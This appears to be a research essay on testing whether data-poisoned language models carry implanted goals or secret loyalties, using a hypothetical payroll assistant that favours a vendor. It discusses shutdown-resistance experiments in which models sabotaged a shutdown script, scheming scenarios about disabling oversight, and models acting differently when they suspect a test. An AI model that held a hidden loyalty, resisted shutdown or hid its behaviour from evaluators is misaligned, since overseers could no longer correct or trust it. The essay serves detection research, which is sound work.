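| Result | Fixed response | Broad association | Implanted goal |
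|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks well of Arden in conversations unrelated to payroll | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chooses the scoring-sheet weights that help Arden | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Recommends Arden less when new customers lose money | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Plays Arden down when praise would hurt it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| All four, multiplied | 0.00000625 | 0.0001 | 0.072 |

Speaking well of Arden everywhere is strong evidence against a fixed response, but it slightly favors a broad association over a goal. The other three results favor a goal.

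Suppose the tester begins with probabilities of 60% for a fixed response, 35% for a broad association and 5% for a goal. If the tester multiplies each probability by its entry in the bottom row and rescales the products to add up to 100%, the probability of a goal rises to about 99%.

That figure is too high if the results share a cause. The last three tests all tell the assistant what would benefit Arden, and an assistant with no goal might take this as a hint that the user wants Arden to benefit. Say there is a 5% chance that an assistant reads prompts in this way. If it does, it passes each of the three tests with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise with a probability of 0.01. Its chance of passing any single test is still about 5%, as in the table, but its chance of passing all three is

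0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.026.

Multiplying the table's figures gave 0.000125, about 200 times smaller than the corrected figure. The correction lowers the probability of a goal from 99% to 31%. The results may also share a cause if the assistant does have a goal, since an assistant that works out one situation correctly may work out the others too. Even if every goal-directed assistant that passed the hardest test also passed the other two, the probability of a goal would rise only to 60%.

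More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, but a control for the shared cause would. An assistant that responds to hints in its prompts should also favor the rival vendor Brill when the prompts describe Brill's interests. If the payroll assistant doesn't favor Brill in any of the three tests, the probability that it has a goal returns to about 98%.

The tester can estimate the probabilities in the table by running the tests on control models, but small samples limit how strong the evidence can be. If none of 20 models trained on an arbitrary rule passes a test, the true pass rate could still be as high as 16%. If the pass rate among goal-directed models is 50%, the tester could be confident only that the likelihood ratio is at least about 3.

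### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

To compute MEG, the tester writes a candidate goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score. The next step is to model agents that pursue this goal with different levels of competence but otherwise choose as randomly as possible. MEG is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's choices than random guessing does:

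MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behavior. The option chosen is d, s is what the system observed beforehand, n is the number of options, and π_β(d | s) is the predicted probability of that choice. For a single decision, this probability is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the better option more reliably.

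The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG, the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have the maximum MEG, 0.69.

The result depends heavily on the candidate goal. Suppose two payroll conversations are equally common and a recommendation always wins Arden a customer, but the customer is profitable in one and loses Arden money in the other.

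| Hypothetical assistant | Recommends Arden, profitable customer | Recommends Arden, unprofitable customer | MEG for Arden's profit | MEG for Arden's number of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of raising Arden's profit | 80% | 20% | 0.19 | 0 |
| Fixed response | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.19 |

The fixed response appears to pursue customer numbers because recommending Arden always coincides with winning a customer in these conversations. If the tester added an equal number of conversations in which recommending Arden would lose a customer, the fixed response's score would fall to zero.

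If the candidate goals include the system's own outputs, any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation can get the maximum score. The paper therefore warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. A tester who leaves the outcome that matters out of the candidate goals can get a misleadingly low score. The measure also gives equal scores to pursuing a goal and consistently working against it, so the tester has to check which one the system is doing.

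MEG compares a goal with random choice, which is a further problem for testing poisoned models because a conditioned response isn't random either. At a MEG of 0.19 per conversation, ten conversations favor the goal over random choice by about 7 to 1, and a hundred by more than 200 million to 1, but these odds don't compare the goal with a conditioned response. The tester should therefore also measure how well the best rule based on cues predicts the same choices. If the hundred conversations use the same few prompts, they also share causes, as in the earlier calculation, so they aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

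In the paper's experiments in a small grid world, enlarging the target area lowered the score even for agents that behaved optimally, because more behaviors would reach a larger target by luck. Similarly, if almost any set of weights would win Arden the contract, a win for Arden is weak evidence of a goal.

### Ambiguous instructions

A model can seem to have a drive of its own when its instructions conflict. The research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script and finished the task.

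In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment, described in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately took the action that would shut it down.

| Condition | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
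| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. The team concludes that the models resisted because the instructions didn't make clear whether shutdown or the maths problems came first. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they think this experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

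Palisade's own clearer instructions were less effective. They reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but did not eliminate it, according to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Neither a survival drive nor a simple conflict between instructions obviously predicts this.

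A reader commenting on the DeepMind post objects that a model resisting shutdown to finish its task is still reasoning from a goal to the means. One of the researchers replies that a goal from the prompt is very different from an intrinsic goal that carries over to other contexts. An assistant that thinks the user wants Arden to win has a goal from the prompt, but an implanted goal would have to be intrinsic.

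To check for this kind of confusion, the tester can state in every prompt that the user's interests take priority over any vendor's. If the assistant then stops favoring Arden, ambiguity is a plausible explanation, but a direct instruction might also override an implanted goal. The clean fine-tune is a better check, because it should also favor Arden on the same prompts if unclear instructions are the cause. The shutdown experiments had no equivalent control, because nobody had a copy of Gemini known to lack a survival drive.

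### Role-play and the tester's own cues

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without considering how often apes would produce impressive combinations by chance.

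The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unintentionally prompted Nim to make the right signs. Terrace also proposed that chimpanzees produced apparent sentences because they had learned that rapid, almost random signing brought food sooner. One of Nim's sequences consisted of 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

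A striking transcript in which the payroll assistant plots on Arden's behalf could mislead a tester in the same way. The tester should report how many transcripts it was chosen from and how often the clean fine-tune produced something similar. Anyone who knows which model is poisoned may also ask it more leading questions or score its answers more generously, so whoever does either shouldn't know which model is which.

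A dramatic scenario can prompt a model to play a schemer. Summerfield and colleagues point out that training text contains many human schemes for models to copy. They also describe an experiment in which models were told to achieve their goal at all costs and then given an opportunity to disable oversight. As with the personas discussed earlier, a model could play such a part without considering the consequences. To check, the tester can rewrite the scenario as dull office correspondence with the same consequences for Arden. If the drama prompted the role-play, it should fade in the rewrite, and the clean fine-tune should also have shown it in the dramatic version. If the poisoned examples taught the model to play an agent of Arden, the rewrite won't remove that role, and the tester has to check whether the model's choices depend on their consequences.

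The comparison with apes concerns research methods and doesn't show that models lack hidden goals. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously, and note that AI agents already form useful subgoals that nobody gave them. Testers have an advantage over Terrace because they can run an unpoisoned copy of the model on the same prompts.

### Inferences from the model's own identity

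Loyal-looking behavior can also come from information a model has about itself. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4, which sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the chatbot for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched the web and Musk's posts on X for his stance, then answered "Israel."

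Secret loyalty was a reasonable hypothesis for why Grok searched for Elon Musk's views. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* refers to a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views, and The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) mentions Musk's deliberate efforts to shape Grok's politics.

But Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to seek sources representing all sides, and Willison found none to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its own. Replacing "who do you support" with "who should one support" produced a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. Musk's interest in the answer was the same in both cases, so loyalty to him wouldn't obviously predict the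 change. Another user reported that Grok had searched for its *own* earlier statements and answered "Palestine."

A few days later, xAI gave a similar explanation. When someone asked what Grok thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI added a line to the system prompt instructing Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

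The company stood to benefit from this explanation, but Willison had already proposed it. The evidence is still thin because the comparison of wordings used very few runs of a chatbot whose answers vary, and a new instruction could also suppress a real loyalty. A stronger test would be to tell the same model that a different company had built it. If it looked up that company's owner, it would be using its supposed identity to infer whose views to follow. If it kept looking up Musk, training would be the more likely explanation.

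The payroll assistant might similarly infer that it works for Arden from clues in its system prompt, such as an Arden email address. The tester can remove such clues, or replace them with clues that point to Brill and check whether the assistant starts to favor Brill.

### Behavior when the model suspects a test

Models can often recognize tests. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which models distinguished transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations with high sensitivity.

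*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports that in the shutdown experiments, Gemini questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of non-compliant runs without an advance warning and 89% of those with one. Non-compliance was much rarer with the warning, so runs with both resistance and this doubt fell from about 31% to 14% of all runs. The researchers compare the shutdown message to an announcement in an escape room that taking a key will end the game, which sounds like part of the puzzle. The published figures don't include how often Gemini raised the same doubt when it complied, so they can't establish that the doubt caused the resistance.

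If an assistant suspects a test, the results can be wrong in either direction. An assistant with a hidden goal might behave well, while a harmless one might help Arden because it thinks it is supposed to find a clever solution. Comparing two versions of the same scoring sheet removes part of the problem, since both look equally artificial. The tester can also run each version once with realistic details, such as invoices and an ordinary email thread, and once as an obvious exercise.

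If the assistant favors Arden in the realistic setting but not in obvious exercises, it may be hiding a goal, or it may have a conditioned response that weakens because the exercises resemble the poisoned conversations less closely. Running the same comparison on a model trained on an arbitrary rule would show how much change to expect from unfamiliarity alone.

### The objection from finite records

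A large enough set of conditioned responses can fit any finite record of behavior. If the payroll assistant downplays Arden to a tax office, a critic can say it has a fixed response to tax offices. The critic can add another response for every new result, no matter how many tests researchers run.

Goal explanations can also be made to fit any result, since *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that one can always invent a utility function that exactly fits a particular system's behavior. The paper suggests ruling out goals defined by the system's own actions or penalizing complicated goals. Researchers who favor either an implanted goal or a conditioned response therefore need to state their explanation before the tests.

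Prediction then gives a way to compare them. Suppose the tester writes 20 new situations with two options each. The hypothesis that the assistant aims to benefit Arden predicts each choice with 75% confidence, while the critic's existing list of responses gives no guidance, so each prediction is a coin toss. If the goal predicts 15 of the 20 choices correctly, the likelihood ratio in its favor is

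(0.75/0.5)¹⁵ × (0.25/0.5)⁵ ≈ 14.

The critic can extend the list of conditioned responses afterwards to cover all 20 choices, but about a million lists were possible beforehand, and the critic's hypothesis gave no reason to expect this one. An implanted goal is the simpler explanation because all the predictions followed from that one assumption.

Anyone who explains the results as conditioned responses also has to explain how the model learned them. If the poisoned data contain nothing about tax offices or rent negotiations, they need to identify a learned association that would generalize to those situations and lead the model to produce criticism exactly when it helps Arden.

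This argument supports the claim that the model has a goal but doesn't prove it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites results showing that behavior can, in principle, identify an agent's goal if the observer can design its environments and the agent acts optimally. According to the paper, such assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models, and an agent's mistaken beliefs also limit what observers can infer about its goals.

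### Evidence from inside the model

This study, from February 2026, therefore combined behavioral tests with measurements of a model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through square grids toward a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, and the model received the whole layout as text. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without obstacles to 66.6% in mazes.

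The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes left the task equally difficult, and none produced a statistically significant change in performance. This is evidence against memorized responses to particular layouts. However, the goal never lost its value in these tests.

Results were more mixed in grids with several possible targets. The model always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. With no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, so a conditioned response may have influenced its behavior while it was otherwise pursuing its goal.

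To examine the model's beliefs, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activity. The better probe correctly identified up to 75.7% of squares, and its estimates of the model's own position and the goal's were less than two steps off on average. On maps reconstructed from the probe's predictions, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with about 87% on the real grids. But of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the reconstructed map. Many errors may therefore reflect mistaken beliefs rather than a lack of interest in the goal, though some of this agreement would occur by chance because several directions are often equally good in open grids.

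Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% by chance. Before the model had reasoned, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

These results show that the model's internal activity contains information about the goal, but not that this information causes the model's choices. The researchers replaced parts of that activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they made the replacement in all layers at once and at particular positions in the text.

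Finding a representation of Arden's profits in the payroll assistant wouldn't be enough to show an implanted goal, because the clean fine-tune can also represent profits when it processes a report about them. A tester would need to change that representation from "this helps Arden" to "this hurts Arden" and check whether the recommendation changes in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. Such a result would be hard to explain as a list of responses to surface cues.

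### A verdict on the narrow loyalty models

Lamerton and Roger define a narrow secret loyalty as an objective, but their working criterion is a measurable increase in outputs favoring politician A under a particular condition. A conditioned response can meet this criterion, so their models can count as successful examples without having an implanted goal.

| Prediction of an implanted goal | Published evidence | What it supports |
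|---|---|---|
| The model finds other ways to help A | Nobody tested this | Open |
| It stops when the action would hurt A | The positives-only model misfired in 39% of conversations with extremists opposed to A | A conditioned response, but with a confound |
| It serves A in new contexts and doesn't serve others | The positives-only model also favored politicians similar to A, and all the main models rarely acted for other politicians | A conditioned response in the first case, open in the second |
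| Its stated aim predicts its choices | Some models revealed the loyalty, but nobody tested predictions from it | Open |

The 39% rate for A's opponents is the most direct evidence against a goal. But a simple response to extreme talk about A doesn't fit the results well either, because it predicts equal rates for A's supporters and opponents, and the rate for supporters was 77%.

Following the logic of MEG, we can compare how much better than random guessing each explanation predicts the model's choices. If both kinds of conversation are equally common, a goal of benefiting A improves prediction by about 0.07 per conversation, while a single response to extreme talk about A improves it by only 0.01. A rule with separate rates for supportive and hostile language improves it by 0.09, though it has one more adjustable number. Supportive language and benefit to A always occurred together, so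 the goal's advantage over the single response isn't strong evidence of a goal.

The scoring adds some uncertainty because the judge's instructions list encouragement that benefits A's opponents as a special case without explaining how to score it. Among the conversations lacking the activation condition, the researchers hand-labeled six that had been flagged and agreed with the judge on all of them. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

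The spread to similar politicians is easier to explain as an association, and the main models' selectivity came from counterexamples in their training data. Their weaker performance in the Petri audits also fits a response tied to familiar kinds of conversation. But according to some of the instructions to Petri, one condition for activating the loyalty is evidence that the scenario is real. If the models had learned this condition, they might have held back because the conversations seemed artificial, so the audits can't separate the two explanations.

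The scoring also excluded some possible evidence of a goal, including legal and ethical ways of helping A. When auditors already knew the politician and the condition, the 32B model revealed its loyalty in 10 of 30 direct interrogations, while the untrained models never did. But the audit judge accepted only statements that matched the trained behavior, so it would have treated a description of a broader loyalty to A as an invention.

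The published evidence favors a complex conditioned response, triggered by extreme language and a politician who is A or resembles A, and narrowed in the main models by counterexamples. The case is strongest for the positives-only model and weaker for the 32B model, which is more capable and has no positives-only version for comparison. No one has reported how an untrained Qwen model behaves when openly told to advance A's interests, so there is no measure of how a goal-directed model of this kind would perform on the same conversations.
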